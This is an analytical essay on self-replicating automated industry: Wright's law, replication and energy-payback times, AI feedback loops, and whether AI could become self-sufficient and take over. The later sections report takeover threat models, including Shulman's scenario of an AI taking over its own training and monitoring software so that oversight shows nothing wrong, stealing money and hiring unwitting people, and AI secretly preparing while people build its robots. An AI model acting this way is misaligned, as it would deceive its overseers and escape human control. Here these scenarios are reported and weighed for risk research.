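The average economist in the survey gave a 14% chance that the rapid scenario would most closely match the world of 2030. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century, defined as world output growing by more than 30% in a year. They warn against putting much confidence in this figure, because it comes from applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

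## How replication could speed up and what it would do for AI capability

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double every year, assuming technology stays the same, but he doesn't expect it to. Within a few doublings, he writes, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and their inventions would change production again. Manufacturers also tend to get better at making things by making more of them. If each generation of machines were cheaper to build than the last, the doubling time would keep shrinking.

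### Experience curves

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a steady fraction each time the total number ever built doubled. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the standard form, which amounts to

c = c₀ × (z ÷ z₀)^(−α),

where c is the cost of one unit, z is the number produced so far, and c₀ and z₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of z cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), so halving the cost takes 1 ÷ α doublings. For rockets, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram falls by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the total payload sent to space. That makes α 0.34, so each doubling cuts the cost by 21% and it takes about three doublings to halve it.

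Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* applies this idea to a whole automated economy. If machines take half as much effort to make, they can copy themselves in half the time. Forethought estimates that the economy would have to double between one and five times for its growth rate to double. It would take one doubling if costs fell by 50% each time production doubled, and five if they fell by 13%.

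In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They used the earlier years to forecast the later ones with six formulas, and Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

Wright's law can forecast well even if production isn't what lowers costs. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, so a formula based on production and one based on time give similar forecasts. Their forecasts would differ greatly in an economy that doubled every few months, because manufacturers would gain a lot of experience in very little time.

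Weapons production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of experience on costs from that of outside technical progress, since governments ordered weapons because of the war and not because they had become cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, find that the two contributed about equally. If experience accounts for only half of α, a technology that seems to need three doublings of cumulative production to halve its cost would need six from experience alone. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) also warns that simple experience curves credit production with savings that came from research. However, an automated economy could do far more research, which might make up the difference.

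Which costs fall also matters. Wright's best-known result concerned labour. For raw materials, *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that he found costs fell by only 5% per doubling, possibly because they were already close to a minimum. At that rate, halving the cost takes almost 14 doublings. An economy of cheap robots has little labour cost left to save. American manufacturers saved labour after 1947 by adding machinery, which lowered the country's maximum growth rate. Price data could therefore be a poor guide to how much faster machines would copy themselves, although those manufacturers had no reason to aim for fast copying.

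### Where the simple model breaks down

Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years.

| Doublings so far | Years since the start | Output compared with the start | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 times | 6 months |
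| 6 | 4.5 | 64 times | 3 months |
| 9 | 5.25 | 512 times | 6 weeks |
| 18 | 5.91 | 262,144 times | 6 days |
| 30 | 5.99 | about a billion times | 9 hours |

The series contains infinitely many doublings, so the model predicts infinite output by the end of the sixth year. With one doubling per step, this happens after two years, and with five, after ten. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* notes that simplified models of runaway AI progress also go to infinity, and that real limits must stop that progress.

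Construction lags would slow the acceleration long before then. Once the lag is as long as the doubling time, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the machines' productivity, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. Suppose capital that would double in a year without any lag becomes 100 times more productive. Its doubling time would fall to less than four days. If new capital takes three months to start working, the doubling time would instead fall from 14 months to about 30 days. Builders would also have to shorten the lag to go much faster.

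### Smaller machines and living things

Making everything smaller is one way to shorten both production and construction. A robot arm a fifth as long, moving its tip at the same speed, finishes each movement in a fifth of the time. It handles smaller pieces, but the machine it has to copy is also smaller.

Freitas and Merkle compared the mass and replication time of 126 species and nine real or proposed machines. The trend was

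t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg and six and a half days for a one-milligram insect. For a 100-ton factory it gives ten years, whereas NASA assumed one year for its lunar factory. Several of the machines exist only as designs, so the trend describes living things much better than machines. Freitas and Merkle expect mechanical replicators to follow a one-third power instead, in which case a machine would need an eighth of the mass to copy itself twice as fast.

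Forethought uses animals to argue that very fast physical replication is possible. A rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calculates a doubling time of 1.2 days for flies, assuming every egg survives. An egg becomes an adult in seven days at 29 °C, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 adults in eight days.

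Animals have the advantage of eating ready-made biological materials, whereas a factory has to start with rock. Making a kilogram of steel from ore takes about 13 megajoules, and a kilogram of aluminium takes 76. Ready-made food doesn't fully explain how quickly organisms replicate. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* points out that the fastest algae double every couple of hours while making their own food from sunlight, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. But algae can't generate electricity, build stable large structures or send energy over long distances. A fly builds a brain in a week, but Davidson and colleagues note that nobody can load software onto it. Animals and algae show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't show that a chip factory can.

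#### Small workshops

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman proposes an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre on each side, weighing 50 kg and full of robot arms and automated machine tools. In a comment on Binder's work, he explains that his estimate started from a machine shop that could double its capital in about a year. He then reduced the doubling time to about five weeks by assuming round-the-clock operation, less durable equipment and, with the largest effect, machines a fifth of the usual size.

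Small machines make small products, but once there were enough of them, some could build larger machines. Differences in how processes scale are a harder problem. Feynman lists ovens, heat diffusion and electric motors as exceptions. A small workshop would also still need chips, and shrinking the workshop doesn't simplify an EUV machine. Five weeks is therefore a plausible target for simple metal parts but not for a complete economy.

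#### Molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing would take this much further by building products from individual atoms or molecules. Freitas and Merkle suggest that molecular replicators could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, the twenty doublings needed for a millionfold increase would take five and a half hours, although they give a figure of two and a half days. One molecular assembler they designed, which has not been built, would be at least 1,000 times slower than living things of its size but ten times faster than ordinary industrial machinery.

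Large numbers of tiny machines also get in one another's way, because a thick pile of them can take in sunlight and lose heat only through its surface, much like one large machine. Binder argues that if a molecular economy stored power overnight and sent it across a country, it would still take weeks to double, because its batteries and cables would obey the same physics as ordinary ones. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days for its energy supply.

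### The energy needed to make a copy

A solar-powered factory can't copy itself before its panels have collected enough energy to make the copy. For panels alone, this time is the energy needed to make them divided by the power they deliver. Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because building panels to survive outdoors for 25 years takes more energy. Panels that last a year are good enough if the economy doubles every few months.

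For the fourth part of his series, Binder designed a one-year panel that resembles the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil. It rolls out across the ground, steel staples hold it down, and two thin layers of perovskite, a crystalline material, absorb the light. A square metre takes 4.08 megajoules to make. A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25% efficiency, and after another 20% in losses, the panel delivers 40 watts, so its payback time is

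4,080,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or about 1.2 days.

Local cables and converters raise this to 1.7 days. Batteries for the night and a 1,000 km transmission line raise it to 10.4 days. The line matters because factories, mines and sunny land are rarely all in the same place.

The grid also needs smelters and factories. As with robot factories, a fast-growing economy can't spread the energy it takes to build them over decades of production. Binder's condition for the growth rate, g, is

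g·T₀ + g²·S = 1.

T₀ is the 10.4-day payback time without factories. S is the sum, over all production steps, of each step's share of that time multiplied by the number of days its equipment must run to process as much energy as it took to build. The total is 154 square days, and aluminium smelting contributes the most, at 46. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building factories and processing materials raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with up to 12 days of transport delay between steps, it ranges from about ten days to a month.

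These are limits on the energy supply alone, so they don't show that a whole economy could double in weeks. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to make quickly. His design also depends on parts that nobody makes at this scale, including a battery catalyst that must last a year but has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. He used Anthropic's Claude to estimate the lightest equipment for each step. The aluminium smelter in those estimates has an energy payback time of 16 days, compared with 38 days for the closest comparison in American industry.

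Experience curves probably can't shorten these times indefinitely. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. If every material took only the minimum energy to make, the payback time for the same grid would still be 3.4 days, before counting factories.

### Land and waste heat

Even if each copy took only days, growth on Earth would soon run out of space. The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillions of watts) of power. Covering all land with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is between eight and nine doublings from today's use. In the six-year example, an economy that started at today's energy use would reach that limit shortly after the fifth year, when doubling still took three months. Doubling in weeks would be possible on Earth only if the economy started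 with much better technology, was very small at first or learned to produce far more with the same energy.

Some panel materials would run short earlier. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would last only until solar output reached about 100 terawatts, though seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs could probably do without caesium.

Nuclear power would need less land than solar power but add more heat. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If nuclear-powered industry released 1% of that, 1,200 terawatts, Earth would have to radiate 1% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature would have to rise by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 °C. Extra water vapour and other feedbacks would probably more than double that warming.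 Energy use would reach 1,200 terawatts after about six doublings from today's level. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the land would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) applies this argument to computing and describes waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. That holds only if the energy used per operation stays constant, and chips have become much more efficient. But waste heat still grows if computation grows faster than efficiency.

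Moving industry into space would raise the limit without removing it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* argues that even enormous resources run out quickly under steady exponential growth, so the size of the reserves hardly matters. A resource twice as large lasts only one doubling period longer. The Sun's entire output is only about 44 doublings above the world's present energy use.

### Three feedback loops in AI

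Faster production of machines would also improve AI, because factories make the chips that AI runs on. This is only one way AI could speed up its own development. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops and measure their potential in effective compute, where a tenfold improvement in efficiency equals ten times as much hardware.

| Feedback loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
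|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improve algorithms and training data | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | design better chips and chipmaking tools | many months to update factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | build and run more chip factories with robots | years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over these jobs in the order shown. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and test new software automatically. Much of what chip designers know is tacit, and they have to test their ideas on physical hardware. Chip production also needs capable robots, for everything from mining to assembly.

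Only increasing the number of chips produced requires replicating hardware. Existing factories can make better chips, and better software needs no new chips. These increases multiply, so software and chip technology together could raise effective compute 10¹⁸-fold before robots built any new factories. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, software could bring four such improvements and chip technology two more.

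The software figure is especially uncertain. Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would account for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven would require software to surpass the brain's efficiency, and nobody knows how far it could.

#### When a loop accelerates

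Automating AI research would speed it up at first, but progress could then slow as good ideas became harder to find. What matters is r, the number of times output doubles when research input doubles. If better software supplies proportionally more AI research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes almost three times as long, so the acceleration fades quickly. The range includes both outcomes, which is why their chance of acceleration is only about even.

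For chip production, twice as many robots and factories can make twice as many copies, so r is close to 1 even without better technology. Any technological improvement raises r, while scarcer raw materials lower it. Davidson and colleagues think all three loops together have a 90% chance of accelerating. This estimate excludes regulation, war and other human obstacles, as well as how long the acceleration would take to begin.

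### Whether compute holds software back

The main objection to a rapid software loop is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, which takes chips. A company that ran a million AI researchers without adding chips could come up with far more ideas than it could test, and running those AI researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments.

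The weak-link formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy can also be applied to research. The gain from unlimited thinking could then depend heavily on σ, which measures how easily thinking and experiments can replace each other. Suppose each makes up half the cost of research. If σ is 0.3, unlimited thinking raises research output by a factor of only 2^(0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 1.35. If σ is 0.9, the factor is 512.

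There are good arguments on both sides about how high σ is. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models and stop unpromising ones early. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. But some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and testing a large model takes a lot of compute however good the idea is. Davidson and colleagues think compute limits and training times make it very unlikely that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in hours or days, but they still consider months possible.

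Erdil and Besiroglu make a broader objection in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They compare focusing on intelligence to explaining the Industrial Revolution by horsepower. More powerful engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. If AI progress also depends on many things improving together, faster research alone won't achieve much. This argument is stronger for the economy than for software, since an AI company can train a better model without first changing industries such as farming.

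Past progress is some evidence that compute matters. Davidson and colleagues, using Epoch AI's estimates, attribute the recent growth in effective compute to a 4.2-fold annual increase in training compute and a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. If the supply of chips stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast to keep effective compute growing at the same rate.

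Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, so AI already does a large part of the work in software research. If progress doesn't speed up much, experiments or human judgement are probably holding it back. Chips are scarce, as that year's memory prices and ASML's full order book show. But developers also need chips to serve customers, so we can't tell from the shortage alone how much more research they would do with more chips.

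### What more hardware would add

How much AI would gain from replicating factories depends on how much software improves first. Davidson and colleagues describe three plausible scenarios. In the gradual one, software and chip technology aren't enough to accelerate progress, so AI improves at about its recent pace until robots can expand chip production. In the bumpy one, software quickly raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, leaving a long wait for more hardware. In the rapid one, software raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI helps engineers build chip factories much faster.

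More chips would let developers train larger models, run more copies and test more ideas at once. The 10⁵-fold increase in the table is a physical limit rather than a forecast. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 needed about 22 gigawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment. Running 100,000 times as many equally efficient chips would take 2,200 terawatts, and Binder's panels would have to cover more than a third of the world's land to supply that much power.

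Replicating robots could also build laboratories and run experiments in them. This would help most where AI produces many ideas but there are few ways to test them, as in materials, batteries and chipmaking. Robots could try thousands of alloys at once, and the results might lead to better robots.

Robots would also collect data that AI can't get from text, such as how much force a worn screw can take before its thread strips. A million robots working 20 hours a day would gather more than 2,000 years of experience every day. That could quickly improve their control, because even rare mistakes would happen often enough to learn from. Adding robots would help less with slow processes. Finding out whether a bearing lasts five years takes five years, however many robots run the test, unless engineers find a reliable way to wear it out sooner.

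## Whether AI systems could survive and take over without people

Robots that could run laboratories and factories would also make AI systems less dependent on people. At present, people make the chips AI runs on and operate the power stations that supply its electricity. Some researchers find this reassuring, because an AI that killed everyone now would soon lose its power and eventually its chips, and so would destroy itself too.

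AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument in reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step in making new ones. The argument has four premises:

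- AI systems can't yet run the industries that keep them working.
- An AI couldn't learn to run them in time if people suddenly died.
- An AI couldn't prepare in advance without people noticing and stopping it.
- An AI able to kill everyone would care about its own survival.

### Dependence, survival and secrecy

The claim that AI can't yet run these industries is the least likely of the four to be wrong. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Without operators, most electricity grids would probably fail within days.

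It is less certain that an AI would care about surviving. AI Impacts points out that an AI with no long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. But it accepts that an AI might act like people who kill others and then themselves. An AI could also overestimate how well it would cope alone, or obey a person who wanted everyone dead.

Even an AI that was indifferent to its own survival would find it hard to kill everyone. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes its results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to keep acting after society had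 begun to collapse, so it would need hardware that worked without people. The team still considered extinction possible. An AI's dependence on people also does much less to prevent a disaster that kills most people but not all.

AI Impacts thinks secret preparation would be difficult because an AI would have to test its skills first. People would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. This is a good argument as long as people don't want AI to do those things. But Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their operations as soon as they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper. An AI could then practise every skill it needed as part of its normal work.

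The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed by Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, describes a scenario in which hostile AI systems wait while unsuspecting people build the chip factories, computers and robots for them.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers a less patient AI that secretly gains control of one country through human puppets and has robots there build more robots. This might take about a year, by the article's guess. The robot industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and other countries could attack if they discovered it. A year looks far too short, because a country with a tenth of the world's industry would need more than three years to match today's world total even if its output doubled every year.

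### Rebuilding from what people left behind

If everyone died, an AI would need enough hardware to last until it could build a chip factory. Writers on AI risk disagree about how little would be enough.

Some think one AI with human-level ability could start with a single chip, a solar panel and two robots. The robots would salvage more chips and panels and build more robots from old parts. Solar panels last 25–30 years, and carefully maintained chips might last for decades. Powering one chip would not be a serious obstacle. An H100 draws 700 watts, so about 18 square metres of panels averaging 40 watts per square metre could run it, with batteries for the night.

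Sceptics reply that the robots would wear out first. A robot built from car parts would probably be less precise than the one that made it, and its own copies would be even less precise.

A simple model shows why this matters more than the number of robots at the start. Suppose each robot has a probability p of building two equally good robots before it breaks down, and otherwise builds none. The chance q that one robot's descendants eventually die out satisfies

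q = (1 − p) + p·q².

If p is 0.6, q is two-thirds, so a group of ten robots that fail independently has only a (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, chance of dying out. If p is 0.5 or less, the robots don't, on average, copy themselves faster than they fail, so they eventually die out however many there are at the start.

The number of chips needed to control each robot would also limit the rebuilding population. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could control 16 million robots if each robot needed one, but only 1,600 if each needed 10,000. Salvaged consumer chips would raise both figures.

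The AI might also be able to use simpler methods than today's chipmakers, who aim for low costs. For example, electron-beam lithography draws circuits with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. It is very slow, but its machines are much simpler than EUV machines, and an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them. The AI would still have to purify silicon and carry out the many other steps of chipmaking.

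A small base might be enough for an AI to survive without people if its robots were durable and the AI needed little compute. Today's robots probably aren't durable enough. An AI that cared about surviving would be much safer if it waited, although waiting would give people time to discover its plans or build a rival.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself until it reached physical limits, even if every person suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them.

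At first, the AI systems could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. Once they ran out of improvements, they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to replace whatever wore out. If chips last L years and each working chip supports the production of p new ones a year, the stock of chips K changes at a rate of

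dK/dt = (p − 1/L)·K.

If a chip lasts six years, it has to support the production of at least one new chip in that time, or the population shrinks. The same applies to robots and power stations over their own lifetimes.

The definition depends on what AI systems already do as well as what they can do. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if people still did all the repairs, there might not be enough robots to replace them. Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining workers are essential.

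#### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. Let Q be what people and AI produce together in a field, Q_P what people would produce without AI, and Q_A what AI would produce without people.

| Stage | Condition | In AI research | In AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Q_A > 0 | AI makes some progress alone, however slowly | AI and robots can just about make and power new AI hardware alone |
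| Parity | Q_A > Q_P | losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | losing the AI and robots would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Q_A > Q | research would go faster without people | output would rise without people |

Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero if there were no people to run the tractors and harvesters. Computer chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a chess program.

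In 2026 Cotra thought that AI research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thought the resulting AI would learn physical skills from much less data, so reaching the same stages in AI production would mostly require making enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

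That last step could take a long time, because factories and power stations take longer to build than software. AI production might also reach adequacy without being self-sufficient, since a factory that made a few chips a year would satisfy Q_A > 0 even while the stock of chips was shrinking. Cotra thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

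### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee's median forecast is about 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10–20% (Cotra and Lee).

Cotra's forecast depends on companies automating physical and cognitive work at the same time while AI becomes much more intelligent. Collier, the moderator, asked who would bother to automate obscure jobs further up the supply chain, such as mining particular ores. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do them, just as one language model can now write essays, hold conversations and write code. She also doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. This is plausible for AI companies,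 but less so for mines and power grids, which other companies run.

Lee bases his forecast partly on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, whose small delivery robots carried lunches around a university at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected them to spread quickly. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of repair costs and low profits. Waymo's self-driving cars took years to go from handling 99% of situations to being reliable enough to use, and will take more years to replace most taxis.

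Lee thinks it would take 10–20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. The shorter time is compatible with Cotra's ten-year forecast if the prototype already exists. Suppose companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their shipments every year. By the end of 2036, they would have shipped

50,000 × (2¹¹ − 1) ≈ 102 million.

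When Cotra asked about extrapolating a trend like this, Lee agreed that production and costs become predictable once growth has started. But he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start, while Cotra is more willing to treat them as one.

Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which extremely intelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves. She finds it hard to rule this out. Lee accepts that such an AI would probably find some way to do it, but says it might take decades. Since nobody has built anything like these machines, there is little evidence about how long it would take.

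#### What would change their minds

Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids companies make and whether robots get better at handling unfamiliar situations. If general-purpose robotics stagnated completely, she would push back her forecast for the robot route. She also wants researchers to map the whole supply chain for AI and track how many people it needs. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned* similarly proposes measuring how often data centres, long-distance networks and power stations need people to step in.

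Lee would move his forecast earlier if the number of humanoid robots rose quickly, even if they weren't very good, or if they became cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects. He watches humanoids in particular because he expects specialised robots to automate 95–99% of a job and leave people to do the rest. Cotra would count progress with any kind of robot.

The rapid growth in humanoid shipments in 2026 supports Cotra's view on production. But few of those robots work in factories, so the growth is weak evidence about whether humanoids can do the last few per cent of factory work.

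### Control while people still do the work

Self-sufficiency matters less for loss of control than for extinction. An AI that still needed workers could rule them instead of killing them, and Cotra thinks AI systems could hold power securely while people still did essential physical jobs.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, criticises the RAND study for overlooking this. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing in Rotterdam killed 1,150 of its nine million people, or about 0.01%. However, a German army had already invaded, so the example is better evidence of how few deaths conquest can require than of how an AI without soldiers could achieve it.

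Shulman describes how an AI takeover could begin without soldiers. The AI would first break into the servers it runs on and take over the software that people use to train and monitor it. The monitoring would then show nothing wrong, so people would keep supplying chips and electricity and give the AI more responsibility. It could steal money and hire people who didn't know whom they were working for. Shulman doesn't think theft could pay for a national army, but people who feared their rivals might build an automated one, which would one day disobey an order. The early stages would have to stay secret, because people could destroy the servers until the AI controlled society or could manage without human help.

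#### How many workers an AI would need

AI might also direct ordinary workers through cameras and earpieces, as Forethought suggests for factories. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way ten years or more before robots could affordably replace everyone. He doubts that people would put up with it.

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people to handle the remaining tasks. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because the tasks are spread out. Even if a mine in Chile needs a person for only 1% of the work, someone has to be at that mine. Someone else has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

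The number of workers an AI needed would affect how much leverage they had over it. If it needed a few thousand, it could coerce them or find volunteers. Tens of millions of people in different countries would be much harder to control, which AI Impacts considers a serious obstacle. But so many people would find it hard to organise a strike, and many would be supplying electricity to their own families as well as to the AI, so cutting it off would hurt them too.

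In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) suggests that people might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this bargaining power, though the delay could cause conflict with AI systems that wanted to survive. He also estimates that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century, but this is weak evidence about timing because he asked language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies to get the estimate.

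#### After a takeover

An AI's dependence on people might only delay human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI securely in control would have no reason to hurry and could wait until robots had replaced its human workers.

An AI that could survive without people might still let them live. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. The commenter also guesses that killing everyone would give an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay its growth by about a month. On this view, the main danger is that an AI would expand as fast as possible and wreck the environment people need.

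### When people own the machines

Replicating industry could be dangerous even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. If two countries start at the same size and grow at the same rate, the leader's advantage in output is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. The leader could make four times as many drones and shells, and would need no workers to make them and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with an automated industrial base could be far stronger militarily than a much larger one without it. But if it began with a tenth of its rival's industry, it would need a lead of 3.3 years to match its rival's output.

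The advantage would take time to appear because, in Binder's model, total output takes several years to double for the first time. A two-year lead would therefore initially give much less than a fourfold advantage in output. Rivals might use that time to catch up, impose an embargo or attack. A country with nuclear weapons might also be able to deter an opponent that produced four times as much.

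Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether economic growth alone could give one country a decisive advantage. Countries' relative sizes stay the same if they all grow at the same steady rate, but the leader pulls further ahead if growth keeps accelerating. The table applies a two-year lead to the earlier example in which the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output.

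| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 2 times | 4-fold |
| 4.5 | 64 times | 5.7 times | 11-fold |
| 5.25 | 512 times | 11.3 times | 45-fold |

Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to. Limits on land and energy would slow the leader first and let others catch up, unless the leader had already claimed the resources they needed.

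Shulman thinks a major power that stayed out of such an expansion would be helpless against one that took part. Fear of this could push governments to build robot armies before they knew how to control them. A country a year or two ahead could take the time to be careful. A large lead could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it could also make it easier for one country to dominate the others.

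#### Rulers who don't need their citizens

Governments depend on their citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and Binder argues that this dependence has helped keep governments accountable. He compares a fully automated country to a petrostate, whose rulers can live off oil and often ignore the public. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions can survive when the state has another source of income. But unlike a fully automated country, Norway still needs people to run its oil industry, civil service and army.

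*Liberty by Design* makes a similar argument about people refusing to cooperate. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders, which makes it harder for a commander to stage a coup. Companies and governments also fail if their staff walk out. Automation would remove these checks and could leave power with whoever ran the institution.

Civilian robots could also be a threat. RAND warns that if millions of robots are in use, a single software update might let a hostile AI control them. It still expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could help if people applied them properly. Those practices are meant to keep out intruders, so they offer less protection against an owner who is entitled to install the update.

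### Ending material poverty

The same factories could make houses, hospitals and household goods. Binder thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone in the world could live like a wealthy American.

His growth estimates make this timing plausible. Such living standards would take at least ten times today's output of physical goods. If people consumed half of what the economy made, compared with about four-fifths in the United States today, total output would have to rise by a factor of

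10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 16,

which is four doublings. With a half-year construction lag, Binder's model takes 4.3 years for the first and 2.3 for the second. He estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would then double every 20 months, so the last two would take 3.3 years and the total would be about ten. This applies American figures to the whole world, and poorer countries would start with much less industry.

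Sharing would also become cheaper. Once output was 100 times today's level, providing ten times what the world now produces would take only a tenth of it. The machines' owners could easily afford that, but people without shares in the machines could no longer bargain by withholding their work and would have to rely on taxes, public ownership or the owners' goodwill.

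## How replicating machines could be kept limited and under control

Whoever owned the machines, people might at some point need to stop them from multiplying. The time available to do so is

t = d × log₂(N₂ ÷ N₁),

where d is the doubling time, N₁ is the number of machines when people notice the problem, and N₂ is the largest number they could still deal with. Growing from 1,000 machines to a million takes about ten doublings.

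| Doubling time | From 1,000 machines to 1,000,000 | Growing 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 32 minutes | 5.3 hours | 3.5 hours |

Earlier detection gives people more time to respond, but how much depends on how fast the machines double. Noticing the problem at 100 machines instead of 1,000 gains 3.3 doublings, which is more than three years if the machines double annually but less than seven weeks if they double every two weeks. Destroying 99% of the machines sets the population back by 6.6 doublings, and then the survivors make up the loss. With annual doubling, people would have time for several failed attempts. If doubling took days or hours, they would have to build limits into the machines from the start.

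### Runaway replicators

The 32-minute doubling time follows from a calculation in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). The paper studies the "grey goo" scenario, in which microscopic machines turn the living world into copies of themselves. Living things would suit such machines because they contain carbon and chemical energy, whereas ordinary rock has little usable energy. Freitas put the shortest plausible copying time at about 100 seconds. At that rate, machines released in enough places could in theory consume the biosphere in about three hours. The wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from a single release point.

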